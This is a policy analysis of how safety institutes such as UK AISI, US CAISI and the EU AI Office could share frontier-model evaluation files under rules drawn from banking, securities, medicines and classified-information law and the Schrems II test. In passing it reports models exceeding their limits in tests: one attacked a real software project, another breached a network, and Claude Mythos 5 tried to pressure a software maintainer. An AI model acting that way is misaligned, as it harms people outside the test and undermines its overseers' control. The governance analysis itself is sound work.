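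The European Banking Authority's (EBA) list of non-EU authorities with equivalent confidentiality regimes has grown steadily since 2015. A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Updates Guidelines on Equivalence of Non-EU Confidentiality Regimes* (2020) reported that New York State's financial regulator had been added, which shows that the test can cover regulators below national level. In December 2025, the EBA (2025) added or updated authorities in Australia, China, Montenegro, Peru, Serbia and the United Kingdom. For the Chinese regulator, the summary lists four areas of EU law covered by the finding, but the entry itself lists only two, bank supervision and the handling of failing banks. Such mistakes are easier to make when nobody has to defend the finding in detail.

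The Chinese entry also shows how little the test covers. The EBA calls China's bank regulator equivalent because its rules bind staff to secrecy, restrict disclosure and punish leaks, but few people would conclude that the Chinese state could not obtain a file from its own regulator. In Peru's entry, the provisions on disclosure even include an article of the law on the national intelligence system, but the EBA does not explain whether the intelligence service can obtain European files or how it would use them. Equivalence in this sense means that the supervisor's employees must keep secrets and that the law specifies who else may have them, but not that the state has limited itself in the way the Schrems II test requires.

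The equivalence assessment may be enough to protect banking files, because a non-EU supervisor in a bank's supervisory college usually regulates part of that bank and can demand much of the information locally. EU law also contains a safeguard that does not depend on the assessment. Under the directive on bank supervision, a French supervisor that has received information from its German counterpart may pass it to a non-EU supervisor only if the German supervisor expressly agrees, and only for the purposes covered by that agreement. The EBA held no public consultation on its latest update because it considered the change to have no direct effect on banks, but a bank whose files might be discussed with Chinese supervisors could reasonably have wanted to comment.

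### Securities regulators

Securities regulators have exchanged confidential files since 2002 under a multilateral memorandum drawn up by IOSCO, their international organisation. This system was working before data protection became a problem for them. To sign the memorandum, a regulator must satisfy a screening group of its peers that its national law lets it collect evidence, share it abroad and keep foreign material confidential. More than 120 authorities have passed this screening. They make thousands of requests a year, for instance to obtain the bank and phone records of someone they suspect of insider trading. A recipient must ask the sender before using the material for a purpose outside the memorandum.

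These files contain a lot of personal data, and the GDPR made it uncertain in 2018 whether European regulators could keep sharing them. IOSCO and the EU's securities authority, ESMA, drafted an administrative arrangement to fix this, and the European Data Protection Board gave a favourable opinion on it in February 2019. The Board examined the promises in the arrangement, and the national data protection authorities then authorised their own securities regulators to rely on it. This process did not involve declaring any country or regulator equivalent.

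The recipient may use the data only for its supervisory work. According to a summary on LexBlog, it needs suitable assurances and written consent from the European regulator that supplied the data before it can pass the data to someone outside the arrangement in a country without an adequacy decision. According to the same summary, people can obtain compensation if a regulator violates their rights, and outside reviewers check whether the safeguards work.

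The arrangement mentions compensation, but the means of enforcing it are limited. If the regulators cannot settle a complaint, the arrangement provides for non-binding mediation, and a European regulator can suspend transfers to a foreign partner that ignores the outcome. The Board accepted this but made its approval conditional on full compliance, and asked national data protection authorities to monitor onward transfers, redress and oversight in particular. Under the PCAOB agreement, which the Board approved two years later, decision-makers can bind the recipient. This is an improvement for the person complaining, although the decision-makers still work for the PCAOB.

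### Classified information

Intelligence agencies want to know exactly who will read a document and where they will keep it, so none of these four regimes would satisfy them. Governments exchange classified information under security-of-information agreements instead. The EU signed one with the United States in 2007 and one with the United Kingdom in December 2020, alongside the post-Brexit trade deal. It has similar agreements with Australia and Canada.

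The agreements match each side's classification levels, so a British SECRET document gets the same protection in Brussels as an EU SECRET one. Only people with a need to know may read it, and at the higher levels they must also hold a security clearance, for which their government investigates their background. Each side's security authorities can visit the other's premises to check locks, registries and computer systems. If a document is lost or compromised, the recipient must tell the supplier and investigate.

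The most important rule is originator consent, which gives the supplier a veto over any further sharing or reuse. An American agency that gives the Commission a classified report has a legal right to prevent its release to Japan, for example, whereas the Belgian audit regulator can only object and then stop sending files. Like the FDA's certification, the agreements make sharing possible but do not require it, and the owner decides each time.

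The American and British agreements both cover the European Commission, so in principle the AI Office could already receive a classified cyber evaluation from either country. But its staff would need clearances and a suitable reading room. A model's developer, an independent scientist or a colleague without clearance could not examine the evidence, which would make mistakes harder to find. Governments also cannot classify whatever they would like to protect. A description of OpenAI's safeguards may be commercially valuable even if disclosing it would not endanger national security. Classification is therefore best suited to the unpatched vulnerabilities and the most dangerous transcripts, but not to the rest of the file.

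### The five regimes compared

| Regime | Who judges whom | What the recipient must show | Reuse and onward transfer | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (trade secrets) | The FDA's Commissioner judges a foreign government or agency | Legal authority and a demonstrated ability to protect trade secrets | Civil regulation only, for inspection reports; national agencies in the EU need their own arrangement | The FDA can stop sharing; the commitment is not legally binding |
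| Audit (working papers) | The Commission judges a named regulator, with a member state committee | Secrecy duties, penalties for leaks, ability to reciprocate | Oversight of auditors only; looser rules for passing on personal data than the Commission wanted | The Commission can repeal the finding; the sender can suspend transfers |
| Banking (supervisory files) | The EBA assesses a named supervisor; EU supervisors decide | Four principles of secrecy | Supervision; consent needed for information from another member state | Penalties for staff under local law; no suspension procedure in the guidelines |
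| Securities (personal data) | Data protection authorities approve the arrangement | Promises on use, security, individual rights and redress | Consent and assurances for most outside recipients | The sender can suspend transfers |
| Classified information | Each side's security authorities check the other | Secure premises and systems, cleared staff | Only with originator consent | Notice to the supplier and an investigation |

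In four of the five, someone must approve a specific institution or at least inspect its arrangements. The securities arrangement is the exception because IOSCO has already screened the institutions. In this comparison, the sender keeps less control where the assessment takes more effort. A GDPR adequacy decision takes years and then lets data flow with almost no further decisions. Assessments under the confidentiality regimes are quicker and less thorough, but the sender can still refuse a particular request.

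### How similar are safety institutes to these regulators?

Medicines regulators can close factories and audit regulators can ban accountants, but UK AISI and US CAISI depend mostly on developers' goodwill. This difference matters legally for medicines, because the FDA may send an inspection report only to a government that could have obtained the information itself. If Congress copied that condition for AI, US CAISI could share a developer's secrets with the EU's AI Office, which can demand them, but not with UK AISI, which cannot. That would be odd, since UK AISI has probably tested more frontier models than the AI Office.

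Congress could leave the condition out, but there is a good reason to keep it. A drug company loses little when a second regulator receives information it could have demanded anyway. An AI developer that volunteered the secret loses more, and can respond by volunteering less. Regulators in the other fields could put pressure on reluctant companies, because a drug maker needs permission to sell and a listed company's shares can be suspended. Statutory powers for safety institutes would remove this difference. Without such powers, developers need a benefit of their own, such as fewer duplicate tests, which mutual recognition also gives drug makers.

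Secrecy rules for staff are much easier to fix. In its commitment to the Europeans, the FDA cites the Privacy Act, the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, the Trade Secrets Act and one provision of food and drug law as its authority to protect their information. The first three also apply to US CAISI. The EBA found Britain's two main financial regulators equivalent largely because section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act forbids their staff to disclose confidential information and section 352 makes doing so a crime. UK AISI has no such provision written for it and relies on contracts and more general law. An assessor using the EBA's four principles might well hesitate to find it equivalent, but Parliament could fix this with a short bill.

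Showing "demonstrated ability" would take longer. UK AISI has existed only since 2023 and US CAISI since 2024, and neither has a long public record of keeping foreign files secret. An assessor would also have to consider UK AISI's test of July 2026, in which the model attacked a real software project. The incident was not a leak, and the institute investigated it openly, but a partner considering sending working attack tools to London would want to know how the institute now contains its experiments.

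Having decades of trust matters less than it seems. The PCAOB was founded in 2002, and European auditors were still refusing its requests in 2009, but by 2012 it had arrangements with the British, the Dutch and several others. The main developments in between were changes in the law and the Commission's first adequacy finding. The EBA's list includes supervisors that most EU countries have probably had little contact with. Trust seems to grow partly through exchanging files, so authorities do not need full trust before they start. But the history also suggests that ten governments will not move together. The PCAOB took until 2021 to gain full access in Europe alone, so safety institutes should expect a few pairs of countries to go first.

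The contents of the files also differ, and this difference is harder to overcome. An inspector knows roughly what a report on a tablet factory will contain, and working papers follow professional standards. Nobody can predict what an agent will write in 73 million tokens, or which kinds of secret the transcript will mix together. Institutes can reduce the problem by searching and sorting the material before they send it, as they would have to do for personal data anyway, but the searches miss things, as Anthropic found with its own records.

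The most serious difference is the harm that the rules are meant to prevent. The medicines, audit and banking regimes mainly protect companies against publication and against rivals. If a drug's manufacturing process leaks, one company loses money, whereas a leaked working attack on common software could harm hospitals and power companies that had no part in the exchange, and the leak could not be undone. Even without a leak, a recipient government could give the vulnerability to its own hackers while keeping the file secret and complying with all four of the EBA's principles.

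A recipient could promise to use the file only for safety testing, much as the Europeans promise the FDA to use its reports only for civil regulation. That would forbid using an unpatched flaw from the file in an attack. But the FDA has little reason to suspect EMA of wanting its reports for anything else, whereas every government with an intelligence service has a use for an unpatched flaw. The sender would also find it very hard to detect a breach, since an attack made with a shared flaw looks the same as one made by somebody who found the flaw independently. Originator consent has the same weakness, because it works only if the recipient asks. For this part of the file, it is often safer to tell the software's maker first and send the transcript abroad once a fix is out, when it is much less useful to an attacker but still almost as useful to a foreign institute studying the model.

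## Can the Schrems II test work when the recipient is a government?

In both Schrems cases, one Facebook company sent data to another, and the NSA was a third party with the power to take it. If UK AISI sends the Zero Energy file to US CAISI, the American government is the intended recipient. A test that limits a state's access to data seems out of place when the purpose of the transfer is to give the data to a state.

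The Schrems II test is easier to apply to the US government if its agencies are treated as separate recipients. British officials may want US CAISI to study how GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without wanting the NSA to use the same software flaws against others. The NSA's position is then much like its position in relation to Facebook's data, because it has its own reasons to want the file and perhaps the power to get it. The test therefore has to deal mainly with onward transfer between agencies of the same government.

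The US government is in one respect an easier recipient than Facebook, because it can make promises on the NSA's behalf. Standard contractual clauses were weak because a company can't do that. However, a promise about the intelligence agencies would have to come from the White House or the Director of National Intelligence, since a memorandum with NIST would commit only NIST.

### Passenger data for Canada

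The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) has already examined data transfers to a government. Its Opinion 1/15 concerned a draft agreement under which airlines would send Canada the booking records of everyone flying there from the EU. Verfassungsblog's *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (2017) notes that the Court had never before tested a draft international agreement against the Charter.

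The records included names, itineraries, contact details, and payment and baggage information. A designated Canadian authority would run them through software before each plane landed to look for possible terrorists and serious criminals. It could keep the records for five years.

The Court applied essential equivalence to this transfer, as it had in Schrems I (paragraphs 93 and 134). It had no objection in principle to a government receiving the data. Fighting terrorism can justify even serious interference with privacy, and Canada could screen every passenger because they all have to go through border control anyway. The Court also considered results, which it did not do in Schrems II. The European Commission reported that the processing had helped bring about 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in a year, and the Court accepted that the transfers were an appropriate way to protect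 the public.

It still rejected the draft, mostly because the rules on what Canada could do with the data were too loose.

| What the draft allowed | What the Court required |
|---|---|
| Vague categories of data, including a free-text field for "general remarks" | A clear and precise definition of the data (paragraphs 155–163) |
| Transfer of sensitive data, such as religion or health | No such transfers without a very solid justification, which was missing (165–167) |
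| Use to keep the public administration accountable, or to comply with any court order or subpoena | Narrower wording, because these purposes were too vague (181) |
| Further use after the border check, and disclosure to other agencies | Objective criteria and, except in urgent cases, prior review by a court or independent body (200–203, 208, 212) |
| Canada's own judgement on which other countries could have the data | Disclosure only to countries with an equivalent EU agreement or an adequacy decision that covers the receiving authorities (213–215) |
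| Storage of everyone's data for five years | Storage after departure only for people whom objective evidence links to a risk (204–209) |
| General information on a website | Individual notice of further use or disclosure, once it can no longer harm an investigation (220–225) |
| Oversight by an independent authority, or by an administrative body with a record of autonomy | An independent authority that takes no instructions (230–231) |

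The draft agreement met the redress requirement because people of any nationality could go to a Canadian tribunal. The EU and Canada signed a revised agreement in October 2024, more than seven years later.

Opinion 1/15 is an imperfect precedent because the senders were airlines rather than governments and all the data was about people. But the Court applied the same standard to Canada's transfers of data to the governments of third countries, which are exchanges between public authorities. A government recipient can therefore meet the standard, but being a government or having signed a treaty does not by itself count towards meeting it.

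### The agencies behind the institutes

Anyone applying this to safety institutes would first have to find out which other agencies work with them. In the United States, the NSA has become central under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order tells several departments to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and makes the NSA's Director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. NIST, which includes US CAISI, has only a consultative role.

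This settled, at least formally, a dispute inside the government. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. Early access is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

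The NSA also uses the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The article also cites a New York Times report that the agency was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

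British intelligence is more directly connected to the safety institute. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were working out how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents.

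None of this proves that either institute has given a foreign partner's file to an intelligence agency, and access to a model is different from access to another government's transcripts. But a cautious sender would have to assume that such a file could easily reach an intelligence agency unless a rule prevented it.

### Which agencies may see the file?

The first of the four guarantees requires clear, precise and accessible rules. For evaluation data, the rules should above all state who may read it.

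The draft agreement considered in Opinion 1/15 did not name the other Canadian agencies that might receive passenger data. It described them by function, and allowed disclosure only to those that needed the data for the agreement's purposes and would protect it equally well. The Court found that description clear enough (paragraph 184), but wanted prior review of the disclosures.

A list of named bodies would be safer here than a description by function. "Agencies responsible for cyber security", for example, would cover the NSA, which defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones. For the NSA and GCHQ, the list should name the unit. It would also have to cover the experts from other agencies who, NIST has said, may take part in US CAISI's evaluations.

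The Court's objection to the free-text field is harder to address. The field could contain anything, including information unrelated to the purpose of the transfer, and so could an agent's transcript. Institutes could define categories, such as "transcripts of cyber tests in simulated networks", and require the sender to search each transcript for material outside them, but anything the search missed would still be transferred.

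Accessibility is even harder to satisfy, because the American process depends on a classified benchmark. The benchmark can reasonably stay secret, like other test questions, but that reasoning does not apply to the list of agencies that may read a foreign file. Publishing the list would reveal nothing about the file's contents, and without it, UK AISI could not truthfully tell developers who might see their information.

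### What may the recipient do with a software flaw?

The second guarantee limits a state's use of data to what is strictly necessary for a legitimate aim. In an exchange between institutes, that aim would be to understand and reduce the risks from AI models, and the necessity requirement would bar other uses of the data.

Suppose the British transcripts show that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited an unknown flaw in a common remote-access program. UK AISI sent them so that US CAISI could reproduce the attack and learn how the model found the flaw. US CAISI could also alert the agency that protects civilian federal networks. This second purpose resembles one the Court approved. The Canadian draft allowed officials to use passenger data in exceptional cases to protect someone's life or prevent a serious public health risk, and the Court considered this precise and limited enough (paragraph 180).

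The NSA might also want to look for signs that Chinese hackers were already exploiting the flaw, or to use the flaw itself to break into a foreign ministry's computers. The first use is defensive, and a sender might well agree to it if asked. The second would make the safety test a source of hacking tools. It would also give the agency a reason to delay the fix, since the flaw stops working on every computer that installs the fix. Until a computer has the fix, criminals may find the flaw too.

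The American and British governments have procedures for choosing between telling a software maker about a flaw and keeping it for intelligence work. The United States published its rules in 2017, and GCHQ published an outline of its process in 2018. Both favour disclosure by default but make exceptions for flaws that come from partners. The American rules allow agreements with foreign partners to restrict the government's decision, and send such cases to the chair of the review board instead of the whole board. GCHQ exempts a flaw if a partner considered it in a similar way before sharing it. Those exceptions make sense between intelligence agencies that have weighed disclosure themselves, but UK AISI is not such an agency, so a flaw that it sent to Washington could miss a full review in both countries. UK AISI would have to make it a condition of sharing that the recipient report the flaw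 to the maker and not exploit it.

The June order does not include that condition. It creates a clearinghouse to find and validate flaws and coordinate their repair, with the NSA among the bodies consulted. Those tasks are defensive, but the order does not prohibit using a flaw for intelligence purposes before the fix is ready. It does require protections on "use" and disclosure when developers give the government access to their models. Foreign governments could ask for the same protections for their files.

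Necessity also affects what UK AISI should send. If US CAISI wants to know how far the misconfigured router helped the models, it may not need a working exploit for the remote-access program. UK AISI could send the transcripts with the exploit commands removed, then send the commands once a fix existed.

The Court's rule on storage fits evaluation transcripts less well. Canada had to delete ordinary passengers' data when they left because the data no longer served its purpose. A fixed deletion date for a transcript could destroy evidence just when fixing the flaw it revealed had made it fairly safe to keep. A developer's secrets are more like the passenger data. The recipient has little reason to keep a description of a model's safeguards once the developer has retired the model, unless newer models use the same safeguards.

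### Who checks the recipient?

The third guarantee is independent oversight. An overseer would need to inspect the logs of who opened, copied or forwarded a file and compare them with the list of permitted readers. It would also need to see the file, because it could not tell whether an official had misused a flaw without knowing what the flaw was. Intelligence-sharing agreements often stop recipients from showing foreign material to third parties, so the sender should state in advance that the overseer does not count as a third party.

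Under Opinion 1/15, an independent body should approve any new use or disclosure in advance, except in an emergency, and the overseer must not take orders from another authority. Britain comes fairly close to meeting these conditions at GCHQ, because the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, already oversees the agency and how it handles vulnerabilities. But UK AISI is not an intelligence agency, and the Commissioner has no general responsibility for its files.

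The United States has a wider gap. Even with a quorum, PCLOB would not fill it, because its mandate covers privacy in counter-terrorism rather than software flaws or trade secrets. The Commerce Department's inspector general can investigate US CAISI but not the NSA, and the President can dismiss inspectors general.

Mingyan Liu raises a related objection to the June order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The NSA's Director has authority over both the standard for frontier models and the decision on which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and suitable staff and do not depend on developers for money. These centres would be useful for checking the science, but they would probably fail the European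 standard as overseers of foreign files, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, the NSA's parent.

Publication would be a weaker check, and it too is in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. In a letter of 26 June 2026, Senator Budd asked two White House officials about reports that US CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). If those reports are right, foreign partners will have fewer ways to notice that a file has ended up where it should not.

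### Who may complain?

Redress is the guarantee that changes most. In Schrems II the complainant was obvious, because the data was about a person with rights. A file on Zero Energy has several possible complainants with different interests.

People whose data is in the file keep the rights they already have. The software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 tried to pressure could complain if a foreign agency misused the transcripts. Under Opinion 1/15, the agency should tell the maintainer about any further use once notice would no longer harm an investigation. However, the agency would have nobody to notify about most of the file.

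**The developer** has more to lose and can afford lawyers. A contract could in principle give OpenAI the right to complain to the overseer if its safeguard design reached an agency not on the list. The June order gives it no such right, since section 5(c) states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the United States.

For now, a developer can refuse to cooperate. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test the model before its September 2026 launch, although similar American organisations had access. The report does not connect this with any misuse of information, and some observers saw the decision as protectionist, but it shows how easily a developer can cut off an institute. Refusal is a crude remedy because, if US CAISI leaked a secret it had received from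 London, the developer might punish UK AISI, and the public would lose a test.

The sending government is best placed to complain about most of the file. It knows what it sent and on what terms, its officials can see secret evidence, and it can stop sending. But it may not want to complain. GCHQ and the NSA work closely together, and if the NSA used a flaw described in a British file to spy on a common adversary, parts of the British government might welcome it.

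The companies and hospitals that run the flawed software would have a better reason to object, but they would never hear about it. The overseer should therefore be able to open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, which the DPF's Review Court cannot do.

### Should trade secrets get the same protection as people?

A lawyer might object to applying Schrems II to evaluation data at all, because the judgment rests on the Charter's rights to private life and data protection. A list of software flaws reveals nothing about anyone's private life, and exposing OpenAI's training methods is not comparable to exposing somebody's medical history.

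This is correct about where the test comes from. EU law also protects business secrets, and the Court of Justice called that protection a general principle in *Varec*, a 2008 case about a contract for tank parts. But a company can bargain over its secrets and consent to their disclosure, whereas an airline passenger could hardly negotiate with Canada. Governments may therefore accept looser rules for company secrets than the Court would accept for personal data, especially when the developer agrees.

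The objection is less convincing for unpatched flaws, because the people in danger are outsiders such as hospital patients. They have a strong interest in strict rules even though the file doesn't mention them and data protection law gives them no claim. The case for strict rules here has to rest on the harm that misuse could do, and governments would have to write the rules into an agreement or a statute, since no court will derive them from the right to privacy.

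### Are security agencies sometimes the right readers?

Keeping evaluation data away from intelligence agencies can also be a mistake. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and US CAISI that their models were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all did. In early December the NSA issued a public warning and guidance for companies on changing their encryption.

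US CAISI probably could not have handled this alone. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skill both to test the leading models and to deal with an encryption crisis. Britain has similar reasons to involve the NCSC. The Cabinet Office says two pilot projects helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the NCSC as jointly leading the work that these projects build on.

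The Schrems II test does not require a bar on every security agency, and such a bar would be foolish. In Opinion 1/15, the Court let Canada use the data for security but restricted how. The encryption case shows why restrictions matter, because the agency best able to protect everyone's messages also has the most to gain from reading them. A file containing a method for breaking encryption could go to the NSA's defensive staff, with a ban on passing it to their colleagues who break codes. The ban might not hold, however, because both groups work in one organisation under one director.

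### Could anyone detect a breach?

The sender usually can't tell whether a government is exploiting a flaw it learned about from the shared evaluation data or one it found independently. Access logs may show that an NSA analyst opened a transcript, but not what the analyst remembered from it.

Secret surveillance poses the same difficulty, but European courts have never abandoned rules because of it. They respond with the four guarantees, and the Canadian draft added a joint review of how the agreement was working. These measures make it more likely that somebody inside the system will notice a breach and be able to act on it.

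That is probably good enough for developers' secrets and for flaws that the maker has already fixed, but not for an unpatched flaw in important software. A single undetected use of such a flaw could do great damage, and even a successful complaint would come too late. The objection therefore succeeds for unpatched flaws, and careful drafting can't overcome it.

### Would a major power submit to the test?

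Powerful countries sometimes accept conditions similar to the Schrems II test. The United States did so in 2022, when it created the Data Protection Review Court, and Canada returned to negotiations after Opinion 1/15.

But the Review Court's judges are American, and in return the United States wanted legal certainty for companies that move European data every day, which is worth much more than a supply of British test transcripts. American officials also have less need for foreign files, since most of the leading developers are American and the government can test their models at home. The other members of the Network want American data more than the Americans want theirs, so they have less power to set conditions.

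A proposal to let British inspectors read logs at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters, would probably be rejected immediately. A domestic overseer that reported to the sender once a year has a better chance, because the secrets would stay with the US government. The sender would have to trust the overseer, as the Commission trusted PCLOB, and could be let down in the same way. The British might also find the test uncomfortable, given what GCHQ reportedly receives through UK AISI.

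### Would a strict test block useful warnings?

The test could delay urgent warnings if governments applied it to everything. Suppose UK AISI learned from a transcript that a model could shut down a type of controller used in Japanese power stations. Nobody would want AISI to spend six months assessing Japan's oversight bodies before sharing the warning.

The Court's approach allows for this. Opinion 1/15 exempts urgent cases from prior review and accepts saving lives as an exceptional purpose. A warning also requires very little of the file, since Tokyo would need to know which controller was at risk and how to protect it, but would not need the transcript.

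The loss is greater for research that isn't urgent. An institute that never sees the full transcripts may miss a dangerous pattern that only becomes clear across several countries' tests. *Looking ahead* nevertheless advises UK AISI and the EU AI Office to keep evaluations involving highly sensitive information separate, but suggests they could still coordinate on the less sensitive parts. That seems the right default while the oversight is missing, because institutes can usually make up for the harm of a delayed insight later but cannot take back a leaked attack.

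### The OECD's softer standard

If the Schrems II test is too strict, a weaker common standard already exists. On 14 December 2022, the EU and the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. Its seven principles cover the legal basis for access, legitimate aims, prior approval, data handling, transparency, oversight and redress.

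The headings of the OECD principles closely match the four guarantees, but the principles themselves are more flexible. An impartial body other than a court may approve access, and only more serious intrusions require stricter approval. Oversight can combine courts, parliamentary committees, independent authorities and internal compliance offices. People who seek redress may not be told whether the state had their data. The OECD governments based the principles on their existing practices, which explains how the United States and France could both sign.

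The OECD declaration is a weak test because it is not binding, no institution checks whether countries follow it, and hardly any of its signatories had to change a law. It covers only personal data that governments obtain from companies, so it does not apply to a file that one government sends to another, or to information about flaws or trade secrets. Singapore and Kenya, which belong to the Network, are not OECD members.

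The declaration would still be a sensible starting point for a negotiation. Eight of the Network's ten members have publicly accepted that access for national security needs limits, approval and oversight, and it would be awkward for them to argue that evaluation files need none of these. The declaration's section on data handling, which lets only authorised staff process the data, would need little rewriting. But the declaration has no rule against turning a shared flaw into a weapon, so a government could do that while following all its principles.

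### Which parts carry over

The requirement for clear rules carries over almost intact, and Opinion 1/15 shows that the Court would expect such rules from a government as much as from a company's host country. Limits on purpose carry over too, but for non-personal data they need a new legal basis because the Charter won't supply one. That basis has to be an agreement that commits the intelligence agencies as well as the institute.

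Oversight is a sound idea, but most of it doesn't exist. Britain would need a modest reform to extend an existing overseer's powers to UK AISI's files. The United States would need a body that can look into both US CAISI and the NSA and that a President can't easily empty of members. *Trump v. Slaughter* has made it harder for Congress to create such a body.

The right to seek redress has to move from the individual to the sending government and the developer, and the overseer must be free to act for people who will never know they were at risk. The test still fails for unpatched vulnerabilities in widely used software. It rests on the assumption that good law and an effective remedy can make a state's access to data tolerable, but a government that receives a working attack will be too tempted to use it, and misuse will be too hard to detect. It is safer to have the flaw fixed before sending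 the file.

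## What would an equivalence scheme for safety institutes look like?

Governments that had checked each other's secrecy rules and agreed on who may read the Zero Energy file could share most of it once the software makers had fixed the flaws it describes. Nobody appears to have published a design for such a scheme, but several proposals have similar names, and some of them help with part of the problem.

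### "AI adequacy" and mutual recognition

CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, proposed "AI adequacy" by analogy with the GDPR (CERRE 2023). The G7 countries and others, such as India and Brazil, would agree on principles in areas such as data quality and responsible deployment. Developers would show compliance by using standard tools, comparable to the GDPR's standard contractual clauses, and could put a model on the market after a rigorous self-assessment. The law professor Gianclaudio Malgieri later drew principles for AI adequacy from the GDPR and the AI Act, in a paper summarised in CERRE's *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both papers are about how countries should regulate AI products, so a government could adopt all of these principles and still have no rule on what its officials may do with a British evaluation transcript.

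Mutual recognition comes closer to an equivalence scheme. *Safer together*, which draws on a 2024 report by the think tank The Future Society, suggests that a model tested in one country could gain credibility with every institute in the Network, sparing developers repeated tests. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommended that a planned British law rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, while keeping the power to act directly in an emergency.

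Brussels could accept London's conclusions about GPT-6.2 Astra without receiving any files. But it would then have to trust that London had judged the effect of the misconfigured router correctly, and few governments would do that for a model that can break into hardened networks. An institute will probably want to read several of a partner's files before it accepts conclusions without them, so mutual recognition is more likely to develop from file sharing than to replace it.

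*Looking ahead*, the 2025 Oxford brief on the EU AI Office and UK AISI, gives the most detailed advice for a particular pair of institutes. It sorts their shared tasks into four levels of engagement: collaboration (solving a problem together), coordination (adapting their work to each other's), communication (only keeping each other informed) and separation (working alone).

The brief lists mutual recognition of results under collaboration, along with joint tests of models already on the market. It puts under separation the tests that need very sensitive information or special access to a model, because a larger group of readers gives attackers more ways to gain access. Zero Energy would belong there, since UK AISI tested the models with their safeguards off.

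That was good advice for two bodies with no agreed secrecy rules, one of which had not yet run a technical evaluation. However, the argument depends on how many people can see the information, and an agreement can limit access by naming the readers and recording what they open. Some material could then move out of the separate category. The brief suggests starting with a memorandum of understanding and leaves the details to others.

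A scheme would therefore have to take its parts from existing law: the FDA's practice of certifying a named body, the originator consent required by the rules on classified information, and the limits Schrems II places on the recipient state.

### Who would judge whom?

Under the GDPR, the European Commission assesses other countries' data protection because Europeans' personal data flows out of the EU. Evaluation data mostly flows into the EU, because most of the leading developers are American and the American and British institutes have the most experience testing these developers' models. The US and UK governments would therefore usually have to decide whether the EU can keep the data confidential.

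A British assessor would find that EU officials have a treaty duty of professional secrecy and that Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and public security. The assessor might worry about the outside experts the Commission can appoint and about the public's right to request Commission documents, although that right has exceptions for security and commercial interests.

Developers would worry instead that the AI Office can fine them. OpenAI might tell UK AISI frankly about a weak safeguard because UK AISI cannot fine it. An agreement could forbid the AI Office to use a British file as evidence, but this would protect OpenAI only partly. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national competition authorities could not use certain information from the Commission as evidence, but did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could consider it when deciding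 whether to open their own case. The AI Office could likewise read about the weak safeguard and then demand the same facts from OpenAI under Article 91.

These powers also give the EU something to trade. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. If companies stopped cooperating, the AI Office might be the only one of the three institutes that could still require access to a model.

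The US government can also keep a foreign institute from obtaining evaluation data in the first place. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. According to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release, but had reversed this by 11 October. An equivalence finding between the UK and the EU would not have helped during those weeks, because the UK could not have shared results for models it had not tested.

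Some American material would remain outside an equivalence scheme. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that the United States now tests models through a classified process as well as through US CAISI. The United States could share results from the classified process with another country only under a security-of-information agreement, even if it considered that country's ordinary secrecy rules adequate.

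### Three forms the scheme could take

The simplest form is a unilateral finding, which needs action by only one government. The UK government could declare that the AI Office keeps secrets as well as UK AISI does, and start sending it files. *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* explains that the EU's equivalence findings work this way. But the other side has to open its offices to inspectors without knowing whether it will gain anything.

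Two governments could instead negotiate a pair of findings, as the EU and Brazil did for personal data. This suits partners that both have something to offer, but it gets cumbersome in a large group. Ten members would need 90 one-way findings, two for each of 45 pairs. Each finding also covers only one partner, so if the UK approves the EU and the EU approves Japan, the UK still has not approved Japan. Countries with GDPR adequacy decisions have the same difficulty. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* describes a meeting where representatives of 15 of these countries discussed how to make data flow more freely among them as a network.

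The third possibility is a common standard with peer review. The Network would agree on criteria, and a team from several members would inspect each institute and publish a report. Ten inspections could then replace 90, although each government would still decide whether to rely on a report.

| | Unilateral findings | Reciprocal findings | Common standard with peer review |
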